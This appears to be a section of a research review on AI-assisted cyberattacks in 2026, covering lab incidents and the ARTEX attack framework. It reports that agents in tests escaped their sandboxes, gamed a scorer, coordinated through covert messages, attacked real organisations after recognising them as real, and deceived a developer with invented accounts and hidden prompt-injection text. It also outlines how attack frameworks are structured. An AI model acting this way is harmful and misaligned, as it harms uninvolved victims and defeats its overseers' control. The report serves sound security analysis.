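Mythos Preview is available only to selected users, and commercial models can refuse to help, so how far open-weight models lag behind matters to anyone a provider would turn away. In July 2026, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's shorter tasks as Opus 4.6, from four months earlier. On the 32-step network, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing at about the level of Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the shorter tasks but did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was never a leading model for hacking. AISI can't tell whether the open-weight models stalled because they lacked some hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan.

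The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the network would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at their developers' prices. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the cost of one with Opus 4.6, although repeated attempts are of little use if the model always gets stuck at the same step. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's testing. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can entirely remove its safeguards.

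Since Opus 4.6 was one of the two models in RAND's retest, an open-weight model could probably have solved many of the same exercises by June 2026, and no provider could have stopped its operator by closing an account. AISI's results do not show that someone could do this on a home computer, because a model has to be much smaller to run on one. Singer and colleagues also tested Incalmo with older open-weight models from DeepSeek and Meta, which failed to follow instructions and could not run commands correctly. The success of Haiku 3.5 shows that a small model can do far more when the harness handles the details, but Haiku is a commercial model that runs on Anthropic's servers. A harness could also help small models running on an attacker's own hardware, but there is much less evidence about them than about large models.

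### What the tests leave out

Hardly anyone was trying to stop the agents in these tests. AISI says its simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive software, and that agents are not penalized for setting off alarms. On the university network, the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Sperisen and colleagues believe tests without defenders are now too easy to be informative, and that future tests should include people who can detect an attack and respond. Such tests are expensive, and the results depend on how good the defenders are.

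A defender would matter most in long attacks. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts needs more than three attempts on average to succeed once. In a simulation, the failed attempts cost only money, but in a real network they leave logs and crashed programs behind. If the owner notices and changes the passwords, the next attempt is harder. Agents that scan a lot before they act, as many of these did, also give a defender more time and more evidence. About half of all the steps in Milner and colleagues' records were reconnaissance.

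Capture-the-flag exercises also help the agent by giving it a clear sign of success, since it can keep trying until it finds the flag. A real network has no flag, so the agent or its operator has to judge whether a password works or a document is worth stealing. ARTEMIS often got this wrong on the university network. RAND's results may therefore exaggerate what a novice could do, because a person who can't check the agent's claims would have to trust them.

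Most of the tests also start partway through an attack. AISI places the agent inside the network, and Lin and colleagues gave every tester a student's account. Getting that first access can be hard, but the FortiGate attacker gained it hundreds of times through weak passwords. None of the tests involved tricking employees.

Not all of these omissions make agents look more dangerous than they are. Many organisations have nobody watching their networks at night, and attackers can look for them. The university had decent security, but all ten professionals still found at least one critical flaw in the time allowed. AISI's tests are a poor guide to an attack on a bank with a full security team, but they may be quite close to an attack on a small company that has not installed its updates.

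The most useful test not yet run would have novices direct 2026 agents against a network with defenders. RAND has tested novices using chatbots and, separately, agents operated by researchers. Until someone tests novices with agents, the claim that agents let unskilled people carry out real intrusions is extrapolated from exercises.

AISI plans to add active defences to its simulations. It already lets some agents use the open internet, as a human attacker would. In the summer of 2026, it found that agents in one such test had acted against real people and organisations.

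## Laboratory agents that attacked real systems in 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents taking their security tests had attacked organisations nobody had given them as targets. The testers had told the agents to break into something, meaning a system inside the test. In the GTG-1002 and FortiGate campaigns, by contrast, people chose the victims.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

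Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems behind Hugging Face's website, where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the break-in in a technical report that August. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require a working exploit for a particular flaw. Agents submit their answers as in a capture-the-flag exercise. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do without them.

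An unreleased research model did most of the hacking. OpenAI had trained it to keep working on hard problems and to cooperate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the open internet, but they reached it by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the company's internal software.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The next day, agents uploaded a specially made dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal credentials, and later one that made the servers run commands. Less than 13 hours after running their first command, the agents had administrative access across several groups of servers. They also copied four private collections of source code. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until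 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of those joined the attack. All were separate runs of a few models. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received work traceable to that agent.

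The two reports give different reasons for the attack. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But the agents assumed in their written reasoning that an automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answer by a genuine exploit. The investigators say the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how this scorer worked. As far as they know, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

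The investigators' explanation fits the evidence better because it explains why the agents continued after they had the answers. In both accounts, though, the agents were trying to pass without doing the task as intended. Many had no other way to pass. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these 198.

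Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously while it mapped out what it could do. At least one agent stayed out of the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the investigation on the forum LessWrong, shows that this agent described another agent's uploads as malicious in its reasoning.

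This is much better evidence than Anthropic published about GTG-1002, because outsiders read about 1,300 complete records of what the agents did and wrote. But OpenAI decided which dates the outsiders could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report notes. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A commenter on LessWrong argued that OpenAI should give investigators the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident.

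### Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest break-ins were in April. Claude was doing capture-the-flag exercises run with a partner company, Irregular, and had been told it had no internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open, so the agents could get online without breaking out of the test environment.

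In the first incident, the exercise's fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It did this in four runs, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package was meant for the fictional company, but it was available to everyone for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which checked new packages for malware. The agent collected the security company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems, although nothing in the exercise had mentioned that company.

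The third incident involved an unreleased Anthropic model. When it couldn't reach its assigned target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application.

The models reacted differently to signs that these systems were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but continued anyway. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. The unreleased model stopped after concluding that the company was real. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that the three incidents were not a controlled comparison. Each model also had a different exercise, so the evidence for an improvement is very weak.

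Six of the 141,006 runs attacked real systems, but Anthropic does not say how many of the runs had a working internet connection. An agent in a properly sealed test could not have attacked anyone outside it, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how often a connected agent would do so.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of the test setup than of the model. That reasonably describes how they began, because Claude had false information about its surroundings. It is less convincing for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 continued after identifying the target as real. Anthropic was still arranging an outside review by METR when it published its account.

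### AISI's runs on the open internet

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access when it tested seven models on two simulated networks, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It did 122 runs in total, with the developers' hacking filters off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the internet that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

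Mythos 5 therefore went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. These proportions are less reliable than they look, because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. One agent's long sequence of actions also accounts for most of the 19.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that a developer's email address happened to use an internet domain that also appeared in the test network's records. The agent took this as a sign that the developer's projects would give it control of its target. It offered one of the projects a bug fix containing malicious code, then invented a second GitHub user to recommend the change. It also sent the developer malicious emails and hid instructions for the developer's AI coding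 assistant in a bug report.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, publicly warned the developer about the code. The agent used both of its accounts to argue with him, and he told Reuters that he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the developer rejected it.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* points out that the final version of the malicious code relied on an address inside the test network and would not have worked elsewhere. Earlier versions could have harmed anyone who ran them. Demir's account is independent evidence that the attack happened.

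AISI describes the evidence as mixed on whether the agent distinguished real people from characters in the test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged GitHub to be "genuinely real", but the agent seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise.

Some of the agents received the wrong instructions for the network they were attacking, which made it look as though no permitted solution existed. That probably pushed them towards more extreme methods, as the impossible tasks did at OpenAI. But AISI says the wrong instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents did similar things in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

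Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising", since AISI had turned off the filters and given the agents an unrestricted connection. Those choices made it possible for the agents to attack real systems, but one agent spent more than a day pursuing an unrelated developer because of the mistaken clue, together with a hard task and no instruction to leave outsiders alone.

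### Which tools the agents used

The published reports say more about what the agents did than about which programs they ran.

| Incident | What the agents had or found | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A command line, Python, a browser, a way to install software, leaked credentials and public web services | Exploits and a program for controlling captured servers |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Weak passwords, exposed credentials and free email | A malicious software package |
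| AISI's runs | Permission to download tools, GitHub, email, a file-transfer service and the anonymity network Tor | Malicious code and messages from invented people |

OpenAI does not name a standard network scanner, password cracker or attack framework in its account of the Hugging Face intrusion, though the agents may still have used one. In late June, OpenAI's monitoring detected agents scanning ports inside the company's own network, but OpenAI does not say whether they used a program such as Nmap or wrote their own. Ready-made hacking tools probably mattered little at Hugging Face, because the most important steps relied on credentials that people had left exposed and on exploits that the agents wrote for flaws they had discovered, neither of which a standard scanner or cracker would have supplied.

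The clearest use of ready-made attack code came in a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents downloaded a published exploit for a Linux flaw, adapted it to the machine they were on and took control of that machine. The FortiGate attacker had failed at this kind of task even with AI help.

In Anthropic's incidents, Claude used basic techniques that free tools can automate. Sqlmap, for example, searches for the kind of database flaw that the unreleased model exploited, and any network scanner could have handled 9,000 targets. But Anthropic names no such program in its report, and a capable model can write a simple scanner or database attack itself, so it is unclear from the report whether ready-made tools mattered.

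Of the three, only AISI says that it allowed internet access so that agents could download tools for their task. Its *Incident Report*, which summarises a longer technical document, does not name the tools they downloaded. The attack on the GitHub developer depended mostly on ordinary accounts, emails and persuasion, which hacking tools would not have provided.

### What the incidents show about other agents

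People had told every agent to hack something, although nobody chose these victims. The developers' usual safeguards were off, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how an ordinary assistant would behave when a customer asks it to fix a spreadsheet or book a flight.

OpenAI later measured how much its test conditions had contributed. Agents were less than 1% as likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the harness and standing instructions that OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI describes this result as preliminary, and it was testing its own product. Anthropic likewise says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did.

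AISI adds that there is no clear indication of similar behaviour outside tests, but such attacks can easily go unnoticed. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had contacted had detected the break-in, and Anthropic found the incidents only because it searched old records after OpenAI's disclosure. Companies that run agents for ordinary work may never have searched their own records.

The incidents are much stronger evidence that an agent with internet access can reach real targets nobody assigned. This happened in tests run by three organisations with models from two developers, whether internet access was forbidden, left open by mistake or deliberately provided. The agents found their victims through a shared company name, a coincidence in an email address, a guess about where useful data might be, a broad scan and a package that anyone could download. A human criminal would have had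 little reason to choose some of these victims, so being an unattractive target offers less protection against an agent acting outside its assigned task than against a human criminal.

In the GTG-1002 campaign, people approved the riskiest steps, so it was unclear whether Claude could have managed without them. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents moved through a working company's network without anyone approving a step. Most tests use simulated networks, but this network's owner had not agreed to an attack and was trying to keep intruders out.

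This does not mean that a novice could carry out such an attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, many of their attempts failed, and the model that did most of the work was not available to the public. OpenAI does not say what the runs cost, but the outside investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of model access, which they received free, just to analyse them. That gives some idea of the size of the runs.

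GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack is more relevant to what criminals could do, because OpenAI sells access to that model. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced an exploit from earlier in the attack and used it on another Hugging Face server. OpenAI expects attackers to deliberately use groups of cooperating agents in the near future. The attackers would need models without the usual safeguards and enough money for many runs, but once one agent found an exploit, all the others could reuse it.

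Agents that leave their assigned target are also a problem for lawful penetration testers. If an agent confuses a client's system with that of a similarly named company, as Opus 4.7 did, the client's permission does not cover what the agent does to the other company's system.

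## ARTEX, a free attack framework, from release to FBI warning

In late July 2026 a Chinese developer released ARTEX, a free, ready-made harness for hacking agents, on GitHub. Users had to supply only a language model, a target and a goal. By November, spies linked to China and North Korea were using it, as were criminals who wanted bank customers' data or other people's AI accounts, and the FBI had issued a warning. GTG-1002 and the FortiGate attacker had each built their own software to connect models to hacking tools. ARTEX spared its users most of that work, so its uptake over those few months is some evidence of how much the work had been holding attackers back.

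### What an attack framework contains

ARTEX is an attack framework, a harness packaged with offensive security tools. PentAGI, a free framework from a project called VXControl, shows how such a framework works. Help Net Security's *PentAGI* describes an orchestrator agent that receives the user's goal and assigns work to three others. One gathers information and looks up known flaws, another plans the attack, and the third runs the commands. The third works inside containers, sealed-off compartments on a computer that make a faulty program less likely to damage anything outside. PentAGI also divides each job into tasks, subtasks and single actions, so no agent has to handle the whole intrusion at once.

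ARTEX has much the same parts. A planner breaks the intrusion into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with a command line. They keep what they learn in a shared graph, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The graph is a set of linked facts, which could connect a password to the machine where an agent found it and to the accounts it opens. An agent trying to enter a mail server can then use a credential that another agent found an hour earlier.

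ARTEX contains no model of its own, so users connect one, such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok or Kimi. If a provider closes an operator's account, the operator can switch to another model and keep everything else. The framework also improves whenever the models do, with no change to its code. Microsoft, quoted in Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), found that ARTEX uses only existing hacking tools and techniques.

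Other packages divide the work between the model and the user in different ways. HexStrike AI, which the FortiGate attacker used before building a replacement, connects a model to more than 150 security tools. It drew attention in 2025 when people on underground forums claimed to have used it against Citrix NetScaler, a remote-access product for company networks, within hours of new flaws being announced. CyberStrikeAI, like ARTEX, lets a model plan the steps. PentestGPT began in 2023 as a research project in which the model gave advice and a person carried it out.

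The number of such packages depends on what one counts. Yu and colleagues tested five free frameworks, and Deng and colleagues listed eight research systems. Neither set includes the many altered copies, such as AntiFox, which another Chinese developer built from an early version of ARTEX. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reports that attackers used AntiFox to search compromised web servers for passwords and explore victims' Amazon cloud accounts.

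### The first intrusions

ARTEX's developer, who goes by Autumn-27, said the program was for authorised security testing. Censys, which indexes machines exposed to the internet, described it as an AI upgrade to a scanning platform already popular in China. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Google's threat researchers had seen several groups, including extortion gangs, use it in intrusions since late August, about a month after its release.

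*It's Going To Get A Lot Worse*, an Epoch Times article (Fu, 2026), reports an observation by Google that when a system rejected a script for being too large, ARTEX shortened it and ran it again within seconds. The repair is small, but the FortiGate attacker often got stuck on errors of this kind.

The first ARTEX attacks to attract wide attention hit South Korean financial firms between late September and early October. CrowdStrike, an American security company, investigated them and published its findings on 7 October. The attacker used ARTEX mainly to find flaws and break into particular services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*. The attacker got into one bank through a service that let brokers check on loan applications, and into another through a system that supported employees working on their phones. Shinhan Bank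 reported that the breach affected 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000. The FBI later put the total at about 67,000.

CrowdStrike could describe the tools in detail because the attacker had left folders open on two servers. ARTEX ran mainly on a cheap DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. The attacker also used Claude Code, and asked it to help find Telegram groups that bought and sold Korean data. Claude Code can run on other companies' models, and the attacker ran some sessions on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, so a record of a Claude Code session doesn't prove that Claude did the work.

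CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably a single 26-year-old in China. Andrew Yoon, who heads research at the AI education non-profit CivAI, told Fu that the question about where to sell data showed that the attacker was a complete rookie. He said nobody at that level could have carried out the attack five years earlier.

His argument is weaker than it sounds, because someone can know how to break into a bank's website without knowing where to sell the stolen data. A trained penetration tester who had just turned to crime would also need to ask where to sell it. The attacker's open folders are no better evidence of low skill than the FortiGate attacker's open server was. Still, this is one of the better candidates for a real attack by somebody who could not have managed it unaided. One person apparently got into several financial firms within weeks, and ARTEX automates most of the hacking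 involved.

### Withdrawal and copies

Autumn-27 removed the code from GitHub on 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's report. In a statement summarised in Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*, the developer condemned the misuse, denied any part in the attacks and said public updates would end.

By then, other GitHub users had made more than 12,000 forks, which are copies they can change. *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), published by the partisan site Freedom Bunker, attributes that number to the security company Datadog. The fork count overstates the number of users, because people often fork a project and never run it. Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, began its ARTEX campaign nine days after the withdrawal.

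The Chinese security company ThreatBook said in October that ARTEX had begun as a personal project by one of its employees. In November it claimed ownership of the program and began selling a paid edition, ARTEX PRO. Microsoft does not connect ThreatBook with the attacks.

Censys also searched for ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which a user directs the agents. It found 1,465 that anyone on the internet could reach, and the count passed 1,600 in early November. Only about a tenth of the 1,465 also ran another tool that attackers commonly use. The count is a poor measure of how many criminals had ARTEX, because some of the rest may have belonged to hired testers, researchers or curious people, and careful attackers would have hidden their consoles.

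### ConnectWise and the figure of 2,250

The American company ConnectWise makes software for contractors who manage other organisations' computers. Its Cloud Backup product copies clients' email and files from Microsoft 365, which requires broad access to each client's tenant, the separate area that an organisation has in Microsoft's cloud. In October, attackers obtained the backup application's own credential. According to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026), Huntress, the security firm that raised the alarm, said the credential worked in every tenant that had approved the application. It worked without an employee signing in, so the attackers didn't need a password or a second factor.

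On 21 October Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state that Microsoft has followed since 2021. ConnectWise said the evidence it had seen, including information from Microsoft, supported this attribution. CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* reports that China's embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Beijing regularly denies such attacks. Nobody has publicly explained how the attackers stole the credential, so it is unknown whether ARTEX was involved in the theft, which was the most important step.

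The figure of 2,250, often given in news reports as the number of victims, counts attempts. Microsoft said the group used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in to more than 2,250 tenants", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*. A later Vanguard USA article about the FBI's alert says the compromise gave access to all of them. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, which covers the same alert, agrees with Microsoft that the sign-ins were attempted. Huntress's counts, in Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, are closer to a number of victims.

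| Number of tenants | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2,250 | The attackers tried to sign in | Microsoft |
| Almost 1,000 | Sign-in activity came from the attackers' address | Huntress, 17 October |
| More than 300 | A sign-in from that address succeeded | Huntress, 17 October |
| 162 | Huntress had confirmed an unauthorised sign-in | Huntress, 16 October |

Microsoft cautioned that a successful sign-in does not mean the attackers took anything, and ConnectWise found no sign that they had reached the stored backups. But in at least one tenant, a ConnectWise application assigned itself the highest administrator role, and the intruders added credentials, valid until 2028, to other applications. They could therefore have stayed in the network even if the owner had cancelled ConnectWise's credential.

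Microsoft also gave a rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute in the same sentence as the 2,250 tenants, but that rate seems to belong to a separate attack. Between 10 and 14 October, Storm-0940 tried common passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations. It made more than 151,000 attempts, peaking at 2,900 a minute, and Tom's Hardware reports that all of them failed. Account lockouts stopped almost 98% of them.

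Signing in with the stolen credentials required far less speed. Using four of them, the attackers made more than 200 sign-ins that appeared successful in under four minutes, or roughly 50 a minute. Huntress noticed that the sign-ins went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and concluded that a script was working from a list. The sweep therefore needed little judgement from a model. An agent would have been more useful afterwards, for exploring each tenant and deciding which permissions to change, though it is hard to tell from outside which of those choices an agent made.

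In several cases Storm-0940 went from first targeting an organisation to privileged access in less than three hours. In another ARTEX case that Microsoft described, an agent took five minutes to get from searching GitHub for exposed credentials to copying data out of a service where companies store keys and passwords. These are the fast cases, and Microsoft said most of Storm-0940's targeting failed. GTG-1002's agents had already needed only one to four hours to break into a network in 2025, but now a group could get this speed from software it had downloaded.

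### Vapor Panda's 200 targets

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that an espionage group, which the company calls Vapor Panda and links to China, ran ARTEX on DeepSeek and a second commercial model. Over 11 days from 17 October, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries from a single controller, the server its operators used to direct their agents. The targets included foreign ministries, telecom companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) adds that the controller sometimes exposed its files, which let CrowdStrike recover transcripts of the agents' work.

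CrowdStrike has given three figures for the campaign, with very different levels of evidence behind them.

| Organisations | What CrowdStrike claims |
|---|---|
| More than 200 | The group targeted them |
| About 140 | CrowdStrike had confirmed a breach or had moderate confidence that one had succeeded |
| 9 | CrowdStrike had confirmed what the intruders did after they got in, including installing a backdoor |

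The middle figure, 140, comes from what CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop, which put it in the headline of *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026). CyberScoop presented all 140 as compromises, without qualification. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the figure covers the roughly 70% of targets where CrowdStrike had either confirmed a successful intrusion or found moderate-confidence evidence of one. The figure of nine is a minimum, because CrowdStrike could look closely only at networks where it had access or help.

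The true number may lie anywhere between nine and 140. If CrowdStrike relied on the agents' transcripts for some of the less certain cases, 140 could be too high, since agents often report successes that did not happen, as Claude did for GTG-1002. According to Bot Mutiny, neither CrowdStrike's report nor the press coverage cited confirmation from a government or a victim. But Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work against attackers, told Korean reporters that some attacks on organisations there had succeeded.

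Meyers also told CyberScoop that an intruder typing commands manages up to 40 an hour, whereas with ARTEX the figure could exceed 1,500, about 38 times as many. This comparison measures activity, not results. Several agents were working at once on different targets, and they type commands that an experienced person would know to skip. A person can also start a scanner with one command that sends a million probes.

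A better measure of the time saved would be how many organisations the same group could attack before and after it adopted ARTEX. CrowdStrike has followed Vapor Panda since 2021 and says this campaign was the group's first known use of AI for intrusions. The group's targets also broadened to include drug makers, semiconductor firms and nuclear companies. This supports Meyers's view that ARTEX let a capable group attack hundreds of organisations at once. However, CrowdStrike had an unusually good view of this campaign because the controller exposed its own files, so some of the apparent growth may come from CrowdStrike seeing more.

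The transcripts also show how much the operators contributed. They wrote instructions in Chinese when the agents needed a decision, for example telling them to extract administrators' passwords or look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's security software. At a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a file copied from the organisation's mail server in 2022. The file held authentication keys that nobody had replaced, and the agent used them to give itself administrator access and read people's mail. To get into the internal network, the agent combined settings found in a user's mail with a key that the operator said came from a leak in May 2024. A beginner who downloaded ARTEX would not have this older material.

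At a pharmaceutical company, the agent did more of the work. It combined a weakness in the login system with a flaw in how a website processed files, reached credentials in the company's cloud service, and then gained access to an administrator's account. Help Net Security notes that these techniques were familiar. But someone who didn't know them would have struggled to choose and combine them by hand, so this intrusion is better evidence that an agent can supply skill that its user lacks.

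### The price of one intrusion

In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, or very roughly a billion words. Most of that was probably the same session record, reread at each step.

The cost of this depends mainly on the model. AISI's tests of July 2026 give prices for runs of 100 million tokens, based on what the developers charge. An intrusion of 1.4 billion tokens is 14 times as long, so at the same rates it would cost:

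| Model | 100 million tokens | 1.4 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | about $17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | about $640 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | about $1,200 |

Vapor Panda mostly used DeepSeek, but the price would differ for another of its models and would also depend on how much of the text was new. Providers often charge much less for text that their servers have just processed, so an agent that keeps rereading the same record costs less to run than one that reads thousands of new documents. For 1.4 billion tokens, every 10 cents on the price of a million tokens adds $140 to the bill. The worker agents' reading and everything the models wrote would cost extra.

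Lin and colleagues put the cost of a professional tester at $60 an hour. At that rate, the DeepSeek figure equals the cost of 17 minutes of work and the GLM figure less than 11 hours. These estimates are consistent with the "few hundred dollars" that Fu gives for an operation lasting several days, though she attributes it only to unnamed researchers. A student could easily afford these amounts for one target. If each of 200 targets took as many tokens, the total would be about $3,300 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and more than $200,000 with Opus 4.6. Most targets surely took fewer, but a cheap model makes it practical to keep attacking organisations that are probably well defended.

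A group that runs models on its own hardware could pay even less. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* raises the possibility that Vapor Panda did this. Running models this way means paying for machines instead of tokens, which would be worthwhile only for a heavy user.

### Stolen AI keys that paid for more theft

Some attackers made other people pay for the AI models that their ARTEX agents used. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded ARTEX agents stealing API keys for commercial AI models between 3 October and 5 November. The agents searched the internet for exposed AI applications, including gateways, which hold an organisation's keys and pass its requests on to various models. When the agents got into one, they copied the keys, tested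 them and added the working ones to a shared pool. They then used the pooled keys to run the models they needed to find more keys.

Amazon learned about this because some of its decoys looked like services for reaching AI models. The agents treated them as real and sent requests containing the session record, including targets and instructions. From these requests, Amazon's researchers learned that the operators had told the agents to go through countries in a fixed order, prioritize companies' working systems over hobby projects, and grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to. The operators had also told them to avoid mainland China and government sites.

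The records named hundreds of targets, but Amazon warned that the attackers had not necessarily breached all of them. Amazon could not verify what the agents reported doing on systems outside its view, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. It had moderate confidence that several separate groups with links to China were responsible, based on the language, time-zone settings, tools and choice of targets. In another campaign in the same records, the attackers targeted cryptocurrency exchanges and used live deepfakes to get past identity checks.

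Stolen keys spare an attacker most of the cost of running an agent, although somebody has to pay for the first searches. They also weaken a provider's control over its customers. If a provider notices an attack and closes the account, it cuts off the person whose key was stolen, and the thief moves to the next key in the pool. The French-speaking hacktivist had already relied on stolen keys, but these groups had automated the way they obtained them.

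AI software had become a popular target before this campaign. Amazon's decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit flaws in AI tools in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026). ARTEX came out a month into the third quarter, so it can explain only part of the rise.

### Whether minimal expertise is enough

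In its 13 November alert, the FBI wrote that ARTEX let people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets at once, and that attackers had used it since at least August in sectors from finance to health care. Most of the attackers' copies ran on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which the FBI described as capable, cheap and without visible safeguards against work presented as a penetration test.

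The statement about expertise is less certain than the FBI's authority makes it sound. Cybernews points out that the alert summarises 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents. The alert fulfils its purpose of showing companies what to look for, but it adds no evidence about the attackers' abilities beyond the cases security companies had already published.

In most of those cases the attackers were skilled. As of November, Microsoft had seen ARTEX used by six groups that it tracks by name. Two work for North Korea and three are Chinese state groups, including Salt Typhoon, which had broken into at least eight American telecom companies by late 2024. The sixth, Storm-3358, is a criminal group based in Cambodia that has attacked banks. This list is weak evidence of how common novices are, because Microsoft names groups that it can recognise from one attack to the next, which would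 exclude a beginner who tried ARTEX for a weekend.

Experts disagree about how skilled the attackers were. Meyers called Vapor Panda a sophisticated group that had become faster. Rohit Nambiar, a researcher at Google, told iTnews that the campaign was a warning shot from unsophisticated "skids" (script kiddies). CrowdStrike's description fits better with the group's years of espionage and its store of old stolen files. Nambiar also said there was no evidence yet of hacking with no person involved, and the transcripts support this.

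In a campaign that used CyberStrikeAI, a person was still needed for the initial break-in. The Russian security company Kaspersky described attacks by Chinese-speaking operators on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The operators broke in by hand through a database server, spent about a day exploring and then did nothing for two weeks. After that they put a small program on the victim's machine that carried out orders from a model on their own server. According to Help Net Security, the agent took less than two minutes to examine the machine and set itself up to keep running after a restart, then spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later it moved to other machines, collected their credentials and copied a database in less than an hour. It took over administrators' accounts within three or four days of its arrival.

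ARTEX can look for a way in by itself, so a novice could at least start an attack. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) describes the user's part as naming a target and an objective, but the user must also install ARTEX, connect it to a model and judge what the agents report. In RAND's retest, an agent needed little help once it was running. A novice would still struggle to check its claims and might try to sell data that is worthless or already public.

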